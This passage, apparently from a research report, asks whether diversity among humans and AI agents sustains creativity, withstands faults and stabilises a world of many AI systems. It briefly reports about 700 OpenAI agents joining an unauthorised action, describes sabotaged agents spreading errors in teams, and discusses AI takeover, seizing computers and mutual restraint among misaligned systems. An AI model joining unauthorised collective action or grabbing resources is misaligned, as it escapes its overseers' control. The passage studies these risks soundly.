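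People also have to decide what the system is for. Suppose a doctor and an AI each detect 90% of cancers, each raise a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients, and make independent errors. If a clinic orders further tests when *either* suspects cancer, it detects 99% of cancers and gives 19% of healthy patients a false alarm. If it requires *both* to suspect cancer, it detects 81% and gives false alarms to 1%. Which rule is better depends on how the clinic weighs a missed cancer against needless tests and worry.

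Local knowledge, by contrast, should improve accuracy. If the shop manager knows about road closures that the AI has missed, her corrections will reduce the error, and the company can check whether they do. If they don't, the company could give her notes to the AI as data and use its forecast unchanged.

Keeping a person in charge for accountability can reduce accuracy. In the hotel review experiment, accuracy was four percentage points lower when people made the final decision than when the AI decided alone. A website that removes fake reviews might not accept that loss, while a court might accept a larger one so that a judge remains answerable for the sentence.

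## Do mixed groups of humans and AI stay creative for longer?

A group's ideas can get better while becoming more alike, as may happen when a hundred writers get help from the same AI with their stories. To stay creative in the long run, a group needs variety as well as quality, because similar ideas leave it little to combine or to fall back on when tastes change. Many experiments have measured both quality and variety, but few have followed a group for more than one round.

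### Measuring variety

Variety has to be measured across a whole set of stories, while readers can rate the quality of a single one. Researchers usually compare texts as long lists of numbers, as in the *Artificial Hivemind* study. In a simplified example with only two numbers, the first could measure how much a story is about home and the second how much it is about space. A story about a lost key is (1, 0), one about a key hidden in a telescope is (0.8, 0.6), and one about an astronaut is (0, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers of two stories and adding the results gives their similarity, and their distance is 1 minus that similarity.

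| Pair | Similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lost key and telescope | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Telescope and astronaut | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lost key and astronaut | 0 | 1 |

The average distance is 0.53. If readers give the telescope story 5 points and the others 3, the average rating is 3.7. If the third writer then replaces the astronaut story with another telescope story worth 5 points, the average rating rises to 4.3, but the average distance falls to 0.13.

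Some measures compare the words in two texts, not their meanings, so a reworded idea can score as new. When people can sort ideas into kinds, a simpler measure is the chance that two ideas picked at random are of different kinds.

### Better stories that resemble one another

The best-known experiment on this trade-off is Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), which used GPT-4, a model now several generations old. In the experiment, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had received ideas.

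| | Up to one AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, compared with writers working alone | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, such as the chance of becoming a publishable book | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, in points out of 100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The stories of people working alone differed by only 8.1 points on this measure, so the increase in similarity amounts to about a tenth of that range. Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained most from the ideas, and those who scored highest gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer has a reason to use AI even though readers end up with a narrower choice of stories.

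Later studies mostly found the same pattern. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes work by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. But *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports an extension of Doshi and Hauser's experiment in which the story ideas came from ten different AI personas. The resulting stories were about as varied as those of people working alone. Part of the loss of variety in the original experiment therefore probably came from giving every writer ideas generated by the same prompt.

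### Twenty-five rounds

These experiments compare groups at a single moment, so they can't show which group stays creative for longer. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few direct tests. It compared a network of people, a network of GPT-4o copies and a mixed network. Each network was a five-by-five grid, and every position started with the same short story, in which John can't find his door key because his cat is playing with it. In each of 25 rounds, the person or AI agent at a position chose a story from the neighbouring positions, elaborated on it and passed it on. Each person took part once.

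In the first five rounds, the AI-only network produced the most varied stories, while the mixed network's stories were about as varied as the human-only network's. Variety, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, then fell by 0.034 in the AI-only network and rose by 0.098 in the mixed network. By the final rounds, the mixed network's stories were the most varied.

The words in the stories suggest a reason. People kept John, the cat and the keys until the end. The AI agents soon dropped them, but their stories converged on dreams and outer space. In the mixed network, the agents added new material and people kept parts of the old story, so the stories continued to include both.

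This is the time pattern that supporters of diverse systems predict, but the evidence for it is thin:

- There was only one network of each kind. Stories in a network descend from one another, so one popular story in an early round could have changed everything that followed. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with many networks to show that the order was not luck.
- The mixed network gained variety, not quality. Its stories had an average creativity rating of 2.3 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the human-only network and 3.6 for the AI-only network. Its ratings did improve over time, but so did the AI-only network's.
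- The variety score compared words, and it pooled stories from five rounds at a time. A network whose stories changed quickly would therefore score well even if its stories were much alike in any one round.
- Starting everyone from one story made people look unoriginal, because they tended to keep its details.
- The paper describes the mixed network as half human, but its totals imply that people wrote only about 41% of the stories.
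- No network mixed different AI models. The benefit may have come from having two kinds of contributor, and a second model might have provided it too.

Hemmatian and colleagues also conclude that mixed groups sustain variety the longest, but their review relies on this experiment, so it adds no independent support.

### A newer test with a different order

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) got a different result. Two of the researchers also worked on the 25-round experiment. Each story passed through a chain of six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage. The researchers ran about 24 chains of each kind and compared the meanings of stories that different chains produced from the same prompt.

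Averaged over the draft and both revisions, the all-human chains scored 0.53 for variety and the all-AI chains 0.19. Raters preferred the AI stories, at 5.1 out of 7 compared with 4.4. In the mixed chains, people filled one role and AI did the rest:

| Human role | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Reviser | 0.40 |
| Planner | 0.36 |
| Writer of the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewer | 0.21 |

Every kind of mixed chain ended up less varied than the all-human chains. Between draft and final version, variety fell by 0.11 in the all-human chains and rose by 0.02 in the all-AI chains, which narrowed the gap, but the all-human chains remained more varied. Li and colleagues think much of the AI chains' small gain came from rewording. By their count, 44% of the AI's changes were paraphrases, while people more often removed or transformed parts of the plot.

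The different starting points probably explain much of why the two experiments got different results. People given an open prompt invent very different plots, while people elaborating on a story about John's key mostly keep John and the key. The word-based measure may also have made the AI stories in the earlier experiment look more varied than they were. Three versions of a story are too few to rule out a later reversal, but no one has yet reproduced the mixed network's late lead.

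The newer experiment suggests that a company should put its people at the planning stage. Human plans added variety that mostly survived the later AI stages, with no detectable loss in ratings. Human revisers added slightly more variety than human plans did because no AI rewrote their work, but their stories had the lowest average rating of the mixed chains, at 4.5. Human reviewers added almost no variety because the AI could ignore their comments.

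### How many people use the same AI

Variety also depends on how many people use AI. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,400 short stories and scientific hypotheses under 11 conditions. In one condition, people worked alone. In the others, they copied the AI's answer, edited its draft, let it edit their draft, gave it ideas to write up, or wrote up its ideas. Each of these five arrangements had one version with a single model and another with a mixture of five models with many personas.

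In a smaller follow-up, three people sorted sets of 20 hypotheses into groups that expressed the same idea, without knowing where the hypotheses came from:

| Source of the 20 hypotheses | Average number of distinct ideas |
|---|---|
| People alone | 7.5 |
| One model, copied | 1.8 |
| Many models and personas, copied | 7.2 |
| People using one model's ideas | 7.7 |
| People using ideas from many models and personas | 8.5 |

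People working with a varied set of agents came up with the most ideas, but this is weak evidence because they led people alone by only one idea and there were only two tasks. Agents alone nearly matched people when the agents had varied models and personas. In the main study, when people copied the AI's answers, personas added more variety than extra models did. Personas may therefore be more useful for generating ideas than for getting answers right, where they added little.

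To predict variety at different levels of adoption, Nguyen and colleagues start from the chance of picking each kind of pair. Suppose a fraction x of people use AI. Let D_H be the average distance between two works made without AI, D_C the distance between two made with it, and D_HC the distance between one of each. The variety of the whole collection is then

(1 − x)²D_H + x²D_C + 2x(1 − x)D_HC.

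A little AI use can increase variety even if the AI's users all produce similar work, because their work differs from everyone else's. Suppose the average difference is 0.6 between two works made without AI (D_H), 0.2 between two made with AI (D_C) and 0.7 between one of each (D_HC). Variety is then 0.60 when nobody uses AI, 0.61 when a quarter of people do, 0.55 when half do and 0.20 when everyone does. In several of the study's measured curves, variety was also highest when only some people used AI.

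The researchers' fitted model treats work made with AI as a blend in which a share λ resembles the AI's own output and the rest resembles human work. They tested the model by leaving out one arrangement at a time and predicting its variety from the others. The typical error was 0.016, compared with 0.031 for a model that used only the adoption rate and the variety of human work.

When half of people use AI to write stories, the model predicts that variety depends more on how much the agents differ from people than on how much the agents differ from one another. This is a prediction, not a measured effect, and much of it follows from the formula. If y = λx is the overall share of AI-like work, the difference between people and agents has a weight of 2y(1 − y), and the difference among agents has a weight of y². The first weight is larger whenever y is below two-thirds, which is always the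 case at 50% adoption because y can't exceed one-half. If nearly everyone copied AI output, differences among the agents would matter more.

The study varied the level of AI adoption but not time, so it can't show whether a mixed group's ideas stay varied. Nguyen and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2026), who found that people's ideas remained more alike even after they stopped using AI. If that holds more widely, a company could not restore the variety of its staff's ideas just by stopping their use of AI.

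### Go after superhuman programs

The board game Go offers a longer record. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that broke with tradition, and from 2017 players could study with similar programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that Shin and colleagues (2023) found a remarkable increase in new openings and better moves in human games from 2018 to 2021. *Computers and chess masters* adds that Shin and colleagues linked the increased novelty to better decisions. It also describes a natural experiment in which Korean players who had no access to the programs during military service did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

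AI therefore seems to have led people to moves they had not tried before. But new moves don't necessarily make players more different from one another. Suppose 100 players use ten traditional openings equally often, so two random players differ 90% of the time. If 90 of them switch to one new AI opening and the other ten each keep a different old one, most games contain something new, but two random players now differ only 19% of the time. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, which suggests that players did some of this copying.

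Go players also get unusually good feedback, because a program can estimate how much each move changes their chance of winning, while a novelist who tries a strange AI suggestion has no similar way to check whether it works.

### Training on AI-made text

Similarity can also build up through training, because later models learn from AI-written text. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each model learns from the previous model's output, rare material disappears first and the output eventually degenerates, which they called *model collapse*. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the worst of it happens when new AI text replaces the older data. If developers add the AI text to the original human data instead, the errors stay within a limit.

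Repeated random copying reduces variety. Suppose a model replaces a collection of N human texts with N new ones, each copied from a text picked at random, and then does the same to the copies. Variety here means the chance that two random picks from the collection differ. Two picks from the new collection land on the same text with probability 1/N, and otherwise they differ as often as two picks from the old collection did. On average, each generation therefore multiplies variety by 1 − 1/N. With N = 100, about 37% of the original variety is left after 100 generations.

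If the collection keeps everything and grows by N texts each generation, the newest of t batches makes up 1/t of the collection. Both picks come from that batch with probability 1/t², so variety is multiplied by 1 − 1/(Nt²). These losses shrink so fast that with N = 100 they never total more than about 0.65%.

Real models would probably do worse than this, because they tend to repeat common ideas more often than those ideas appear in the data. Keeping old human texts preserves only the ideas already in them. New ideas would have to come from people or from AI agents that learn something outside the collection, for example by running experiments. People may supply fewer new ideas if they start every draft from the same model's suggestions.

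## Do groups of AI agents withstand faults and adapt to change better than single systems?

Few of the experiments described so far put an AI team through a shock. To find out whether diversity makes a team more stable or adaptable, researchers have to break something or change the task, then keep measuring.

### A fair test

A decisive experiment would compare three systems that cost the same to run and perform about equally well: the strongest single agent, a team of copies of it, and a team of different models. The team of copies would help separate the effect of diversity from that of teamwork. The experimenter would then apply a shock that nobody had tuned the systems for, such as withdrawing a model, and record how far each system's performance fell, how long it took to recover, and what level it finally reached.

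A study that leaves out one of these measurements can rank the systems wrongly. Suppose every system scores 80 points a day before the shock. The single agent falls to 40 but recovers steadily over ten days, because its owner has only one model to replace. The mixed team falls only to 65 but takes 40 days to recover at a steady rate, because its members must relearn who is good at what. In total, the single agent loses ½ × 40 × 10 = 200 points and the team loses ½ × 15 × 40 = 300.

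One shock is not enough either, since it may happen to suit one of the systems.

### Machines made of different parts

*Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines* (Hein and Bongard, 2026) comes fairly close to this design. The study began with 100 small simulated robots, each made of 11 weights and 21 springs, with a neural network to control them. An evolutionary procedure favoured robots that travelled far to the right and had unusual shapes.

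The researchers then tied the machines together in pairs. Each connector had five springs and its own controller. Some connectors were loose and others stiff, and each was trained on pairs of either identical or different machines. Training changed only the connectors, so the machines could not adjust to being tied together.

After the training on flat ground, Hein and Bongard tested the pairs in 12 unfamiliar environments with no further learning: slopes up and down, steps up and down, a gap, an obstacle, ice, sand, sticky ground, wind, a treadmill and low gravity. Machines on their own travelled almost four body lengths on flat ground, but only a little over two in the new environments. Pairs also travelled less far than they had on flat ground. Pairs of different machines with loose connectors trained on different machines performed best on average and in most of the environments. In some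 environments, they beat pairs whose connectors had trained there. When the researchers chained 5, 10 or 20 machines together without more training, the advantage over uniform groups grew.

Variation alone was not enough. Loose connectors trained only on identical machines could not make use of diversity when the researchers attached them to dissimilar machines. Pairs with stiff connectors did poorly in the new environments whichever machines they contained.

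Hein and Bongard's explanation is that two different machines disturb their connector in many ways, so it learns to handle a wide range of disturbances, including some that resemble the effects of a slope or a strong wind. In the wind, connectors trained on different machines entered about 22,400 internal states that they had not entered during training, compared with about 47,800 for connectors trained on identical machines. The connectors also changed the weaker machine's movement more than the stronger one's, so the diverse pairs did not benefit only from including a machine that happened to suit the terrain.

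In an AI team, the closest equivalent to a connector is the manager agent or set of rules that passes on messages and settles disagreements. If the result carries over, a company should train or test its manager with a mix of different members, and should not assume that a manager built for ten copies of one model will work with ten different models.

The comparison between uniform and diverse pairs is well matched, and the shocks were new to both. But the machines could not learn after a shock, so the study measured only the drop in performance, not the recovery. The comparison with lone machines is weaker because a pair has twice as many parts and a trained connector. It would have been fairer to compare each pair with one larger machine given the same amount of training.

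### An archive of old versions

A system can also keep variety by storing different versions of an agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software. In each of 80 steps, the system picked an agent, diagnosed a failure and had the agent rewrite part of its own code, but not the language model. The system archived each new version that could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

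The chance of picking an agent was proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of working versions already made from it. An agent that solved 50% of tasks and had four such offspring would get a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solved 40% and had none would get 0.27, so the weaker agent would be nearly three times as likely to have the next turn.

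| Version of the system | SWE-bench (repairing real software) | Polyglot (several programming languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps an archive, always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps an archive, builds on varied agents | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The version without an archive is a weak baseline because it cannot go back after a bad change. The version that always builds on the best agent can, so it gives a better estimate of what variety adds, which is about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot (four tasks out of 50). On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the final agent scored worse than their own parents, and a system that built only on the best agent would probably have abandoned that lineage.

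A SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 with the archive and $10,000 without it, so for the same money someone could have run the system without the archive twice and kept the better result.

The tasks also stayed the same throughout, so the system never faced a shock. The closest thing to a shock came afterwards, when the researchers replaced the language model inside the finished agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the finished agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the starting agent 19.0%. On Polyglot, the two agents scored almost the same with that model, at 36.8% and 35.6%. This shows how well one finished agent performs after a change of model. To test whether the archive itself helps a system adapt, researchers would have to change the tasks halfway through and see whether an old, neglected version provided a better starting point.

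### Practice with varied partners

Agents that train only with copies of themselves tend to develop habits that unfamiliar partners cannot follow. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a remedy called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained several agents separately, saved versions from the beginning, middle and end of training, and then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them. In a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, the new agent worked better with people than agents trained with their own copies did. Training with the less skilled early versions helped it learn to cope with partners of different skill levels.

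A newer result suggests that the variety can come from the environment instead of from partners. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues trained an agent with a single partner across a huge number of generated kitchen layouts. They reported that it worked with people better than competing methods did and could cooperate with new partners on new layouts.

Both results complicate the case for diverse systems, because the training produced a single agent. If adaptability comes from varied experience, a developer can train one model on much of that variety. A diverse team would then need another advantage, such as a member that still works when the model fails.

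### One bad agent in the team

Experiments on faults provide more direct evidence. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) sabotaged one agent in each of six existing team designs without telling the other agents. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or inserted mistakes into its messages. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and worked on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

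| Structure | How the agents work | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Agents discuss the work and a higher-level agent sees their answers | 5.5% |
| Flat | Agents discuss the work as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The likely reason for the order is that the higher-level agent sees several attempts at the same job and can compare the faulty answer with the others. In a linear team, no other agent does the faulty agent's job.

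The ranking is tentative because the researchers tested only two designs of each kind, and these also differed in other ways. The paper's conclusion also gives larger losses for hierarchical teams than it reports elsewhere, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of sabotage, and does not explain the difference. More importantly, the researchers sabotaged a debater or a problem solver in the hierarchical teams, but not the judge or critic. In a separate test on two other designs, faults in the agents that hand out work did more damage than faults in the agents that carry it out. A hierarchy may therefore withstand a fault well only when the fault is not at the top.

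The study doesn't show whether a team withstands faults better than one agent, because it didn't test a single agent with a fault. For a rough calculation, suppose a single agent and a team of five each score 70 when they work properly, and each agent has a 2% chance of being faulty. If a faulty single agent scores zero, a single agent averages 0.98 × 70 = 68.6. The team has a 9.6% chance of at least one faulty member. If this lowers a linear team's score by 23.7 points, that team averages 67.7. If it lowers a hierarchical team's score by 5.5 points, that team averages 69.5. A team has more members that can fail, so it outperforms a single agent only if it limits the damage from each failure.

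Two repairs worked: giving every agent instructions to challenge doubtful work, and adding an agent to inspect and correct all messages. A linear programming team that scored 76.2 without faults fell to 43.3 when one agent had faulty instructions, and the two repairs together brought it back to 75.0. These repairs did not depend on mixing models, since all the agents in a team shared a base model. But agents with the same model also share its weaknesses. When a comment in the code falsely claimed that a bug had been fixed, all six team designs could accept the faulty code. An inspector with different training might have doubted the comment, or at least run the code.

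Deliberate mistakes sometimes improved the results, by as much as 12.1% in one debating team. An obvious error prompted the agents to recheck the work, and they found older errors too. Huang and colleagues also think that debaters running on the same model can get stuck repeating themselves, and that a large error can interrupt the repetition. Slightly random bots helped people solve the colouring puzzle in a similar way, which suggests that a dissenting member can help a group even when it is wrong.

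### Why teams fail without sabotage

Teams of AI agents often fail even when nobody has tampered with them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,642 records of work by seven kinds of team, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Human experts studied about 150 records to define 14 types of failure, and a language model then labelled the full collection. 94% of its labels were correct when checked against the experts' labels.

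| Cause | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not noticing that the task is finished (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against their own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Checking of the work | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

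Many of these failures can also happen with a single agent, which can repeat steps or act against its own reasoning. If we exclude cases where an agent acts against its own reasoning, misalignment between agents accounts for only about 19% of failures. The figures therefore don't measure how much more often teams fail than single agents would on the same tasks.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not solve these problems, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. They changed the workflow of one software team so that it kept revising until a senior agent approved the result. With the same model, the team's success rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6%, which is five more tasks out of 32. This shows that structure matters, but the team still failed most of the tasks. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may repeat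 fewer steps and follow instructions better.

None of these experiments ran a team of different models for weeks while its tasks, tools or members changed. The results on adaptation come from spring-driven machines, self-modifying code and single game-playing agents, and the results on faults come mostly from teams that share one base model. These results identify useful mechanisms but don't show that mixed-model teams recover faster than the best single system.

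### How agents spread trouble

Interaction can make a group less stable than its members. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes two ways this happens. Feedback can make an existing kind of failure more common, and agents that adapt to one another can produce a kind of failure that none would produce alone.

The simplest case is an error that agents pass along. Suppose each agent that believes a false statement repeats it to two others who have not heard it, and each accepts it with probability 0.6. Each believer then creates 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 new believers on average, so the error can keep spreading. If the agents differ enough that the probability falls to 0.4, the average drops to 0.8, and the error dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. But if each believer tells three others instead of two, the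 average returns to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Adding links can therefore cancel the protection from diversity, much as May's criterion would suggest.

A small group of stubborn agents can also change what the other agents do. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had language models play a game in which two agents at a time each picked a name from a list and earned points if the names matched. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, yet the whole group came to use one name. The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. When they added enough of these, the rest of the group switched to the new name. The number needed varied greatly with the model and the name already in use.

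A simplified model shows why such a change can be sudden. Suppose every ordinary agent uses whichever of two names most of its last five partners used, while a share c of the group always uses the new name. If p is the share using the new name now, the next share is

c + (1 − c)(10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵),

where the last bracket is the probability that at least three of five partners used it. In a large group with c = 16%, the new name settles at about 23% of the group. With c = 17%, it takes over almost completely. A manager who saw little effect from the first 16% would have no reason to expect what the next 1% did.

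Automated trading provides a case outside the laboratory. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9% within the day and regained most of the loss in minutes. According to the American regulators' report, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As buyers withdrew, fast automated traders sold the contracts back and forth to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

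Traders passing the same contracts around raised the volume, which made the program sell more. If this trading alone doubles volume from 100,000 to 200,000 contracts a minute, a program with a target of 9% of volume sells 18,000 a minute instead of 9,000, even though no new buyers have arrived. The regulators' account may be incomplete, since prosecutors later blamed part of the fall on a trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel.

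The market had many firms with many different programs, but it lacked response diversity. A large number of them reacted to the falling prices in the same way, by selling or by ceasing to trade. The decline in the futures market ended after an automatic rule stopped trading there for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

Groups of AI agents can also act together in ways their owners did not intend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised action in July.

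### Keeping variety without spreading faults

*Large and Complex Systems of Agents*, a Cooperative AI Foundation course for researchers, lists which networks of AI agents are robust and which are fragile as a question that still needs work. But the experiments do support some design choices.

One is *partial separation*. A company can divide its agents into groups whose members work closely together, but have the groups send each other only finished reports. An error that spreads throughout one group can then reach the others only through that group's reports, where a single check may stop it. The loose connectors in Hein and Bongard's machines worked similarly, letting each machine influence its partner without controlling it.

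How the company distributes its agents among groups also affects how far a fault can spread. In the naming model, 36 stubborn agents in a mixed population of 300 make up 12%, too few to change the convention. But if the population is divided into three groups of 100, with 18 stubborn agents in each of two groups, they exceed the threshold in both and would win a vote among the groups. If all 36 are in one group, they take over only that one. A company that worries about a hidden fault in one developer's model might therefore put all the agents that use that model in the same group. However, that group will be less varied and less likely to notice the fault.

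Another choice is to give agents *independent evidence*. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each accepts the answer in its source. If they all read the same document, and it has a 10% chance of being wrong, the team is wrong 10% of the time. If each reads a different, independent source with the same chance of error, a majority is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. The benefit disappears if the facts in all five sources came from one place.

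Checks should depend as little as possible on the agents they examine. Cemri and colleagues found that many checking agents looked only at superficial things, such as whether a program compiled. One team's chess program passed review but didn't follow the rules of chess. Playing a few test games would have exposed the fault, whichever model had written the code.

A company can also limit damage by pausing the whole group when activity rises unusually fast, as the futures exchange did, and by keeping old versions to return to, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. A pause helps only if a person or an independent system uses the time to find the cause. The company also needs to test the old versions regularly, because one that worked last year may depend on a tool or model that no longer exists.

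## Would a world of many different AI systems be more stable than one dominated by a single system?

When a company's AI agents fail, people can pause them, repair them or restore an earlier version. If AI systems come to run much of the world's economy and defence, there may be nobody outside those systems who can do this. Some researchers therefore want many different AI systems that can restrain one another. Others fear that many systems would race, fight or conspire, and think a single decision-maker could prevent this. Nobody can test either arrangement on a whole world, so the debate relies mostly on theory and small experiments.

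### The argument from undecidability

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues for having many systems. It claims that once an AI system is general enough, nobody can guarantee its *alignment*, or that it will act in line with human values and interests. The researchers propose making use of misalignment, instead of trying to remove all of it, by building agents with different aims, such as following strict rules, maximising good outcomes or seeking the truth. Each agent would be partly aligned with human interests, and if one began to do harm, the others would counterbalance it. The researchers call this *agentic neurodivergence*.

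*Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* contains the researchers' proof, which starts from Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. An AI agent can be built to run any program in the background, so that its answers settle on a constant value if the program stops and keep changing if it never does. A test that could always determine whether an agent's answers will settle could then determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. The researchers conclude that steering an AI's behaviour is impossible for the same reason.

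The proof rules out a test that works on every possible agent, but people can still prove things about a particular one. For example, a program that answers "no" to every request will never approve a payment. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) stresses that its similar result concerns an "arbitrary" system. Developers choose what to build, so they don't have to accept an arbitrary system. In practice, this freedom is limited because nobody yet knows how to prove that a large language model is safe in general.

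People can also limit a program without predicting what it will do. If a bank rejects every payment above $1,000 from an AI agent, the limit holds whatever the agent tries. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues reply that any system of control has the same mathematical limits as the system it controls. That may be true of a controller as complex as the agent, but the bank only has to compare each payment with $1,000. Many harms, such as manipulating a customer, are harder to prevent because there is no such simple test for them.

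The same proof applies to groups of agents, because a group of interacting programs can be treated as one larger program. There is therefore no general test for whether a group will stay in balance, and the case for many systems has to rest on probabilities.

### How likely is it that every system turns harmful?

The supplement argues that the chance of all the agents adopting harmful behaviour falls exponentially as their number grows, provided their objectives are unrelated. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of turning harmful, independently of the others:

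| Number of systems | All turn harmful | A majority turn harmful | At least one turns harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 15 | Practically 0% | 0.003% | 79% |

The researchers' argument is about the chance that all the systems turn harmful. That chance matters most if one harmless system can stop all the others. If the systems are equally powerful and the larger side wins, the chance that a majority turn harmful matters more. But if one system could do irreparable damage alone, for example by releasing an engineered virus, every additional system makes the world more dangerous.

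Unrelated objectives don't guarantee independent failures either. An agent that proves theorems and an agent that sells shoes might both do better by seizing more computers. Existing models also share many of their mistakes, and a shared flaw could make every system harmful at once, however many there are.

### An experiment on changing agents' opinions

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also had AI models debate ten ethical topics, such as euthanasia, universal basic income and the use of natural resources. Some debates used models the researchers classed as proprietary, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini and Grok. Others used open models, such as Qwen and openchat. The models took turns commenting while a *red agent* tried to disrupt any consensus. A human expert played this role in the proprietary debates, and two of the models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, played it in the open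 debates. The debates produced 1,029 comments.

To detect changes of opinion, the researchers gave each comment a stability score:

stability = 0.4 × meaning + 0.3 × complexity + 0.3 × tone.

The first part measures how similar the comment is in meaning to the recent conversation. The other two measure how little its complexity and emotional tone have changed since the agent's previous comment. A change of opinion counts when the score drops below a threshold of between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the topic.

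The proprietary models rarely changed their opinions by this measure, while the open models often did, mostly under the influence of the red agents. The open models also covered a wider range of ideas. Their comments formed more than 12 clusters of similar meaning, while the proprietary models' comments formed at most five, according to the 2025 preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*. The researchers take this as evidence that diverse open models form a more resilient ecosystem.

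The comparison cannot show that openness caused the difference, because the two sets of debates also differed in the number and kind of red agents. The researchers acknowledge that having two red agents probably contributed to the open models' variability.

The stability score can also fall when an agent's opinion hasn't changed. Suppose an agent opposes euthanasia in two comments, and the second scores 0.8 for meaning and 0.7 for complexity. Tone runs from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and the tone score is 1 minus the change in tone. If both comments have a tone of 0.9, the stability score is 0.32 + 0.21 + 0.30 = 0.83. If the second comment is sombre, with a tone of −0.3, the tone score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the stability score falls to 0.47. On a topic with a threshold of 0.6, this would count as a change of opinion. The researchers themselves checked the scores against a sample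 of the debates, but did not use independent judges.

Even a perfect measure of opinion change would not show that agents restrain one another. The open models' red agents wrote more of the comments that the researchers classed as harmful to humans or very risky, and Qwen and another open model, dolphin-phi, often agreed with them. This looks more like harmful ideas spreading through a group than the group containing them. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) claims that the commercial models' rigidity made them harder to correct if they were already off course. But the paper reports no trial in which a commercial model started with a harmful position and other agents tried to correct it.

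A better test would give simulated agents control over money or computers and have one of them try to take everything. The researchers could then compare how often a diverse group and a group of identical copies stopped it, and how often each blocked harmless actions by mistake. Zenil calls the results a "proof of principle" in Dolan (2026), *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help solve the AI alignment*. Dolan adds that variety among AI systems does not stop people from misusing them, which is a serious limitation because the paper concludes that human misuse is the primary risk.

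### The case for a single decision-maker

In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent threats to its supremacy and control the most important features of its territory. A singleton could be a world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could be good or bad.

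A singleton could avoid races that harm everyone in them. Suppose two rival AI systems each decide whether to test a new technology carefully or rush it. Rushing helps a system get ahead of its rival, but each system that rushes also raises the risk of an accident that hurts both. These are the average payoffs to one of them:

| | Rival tests carefully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
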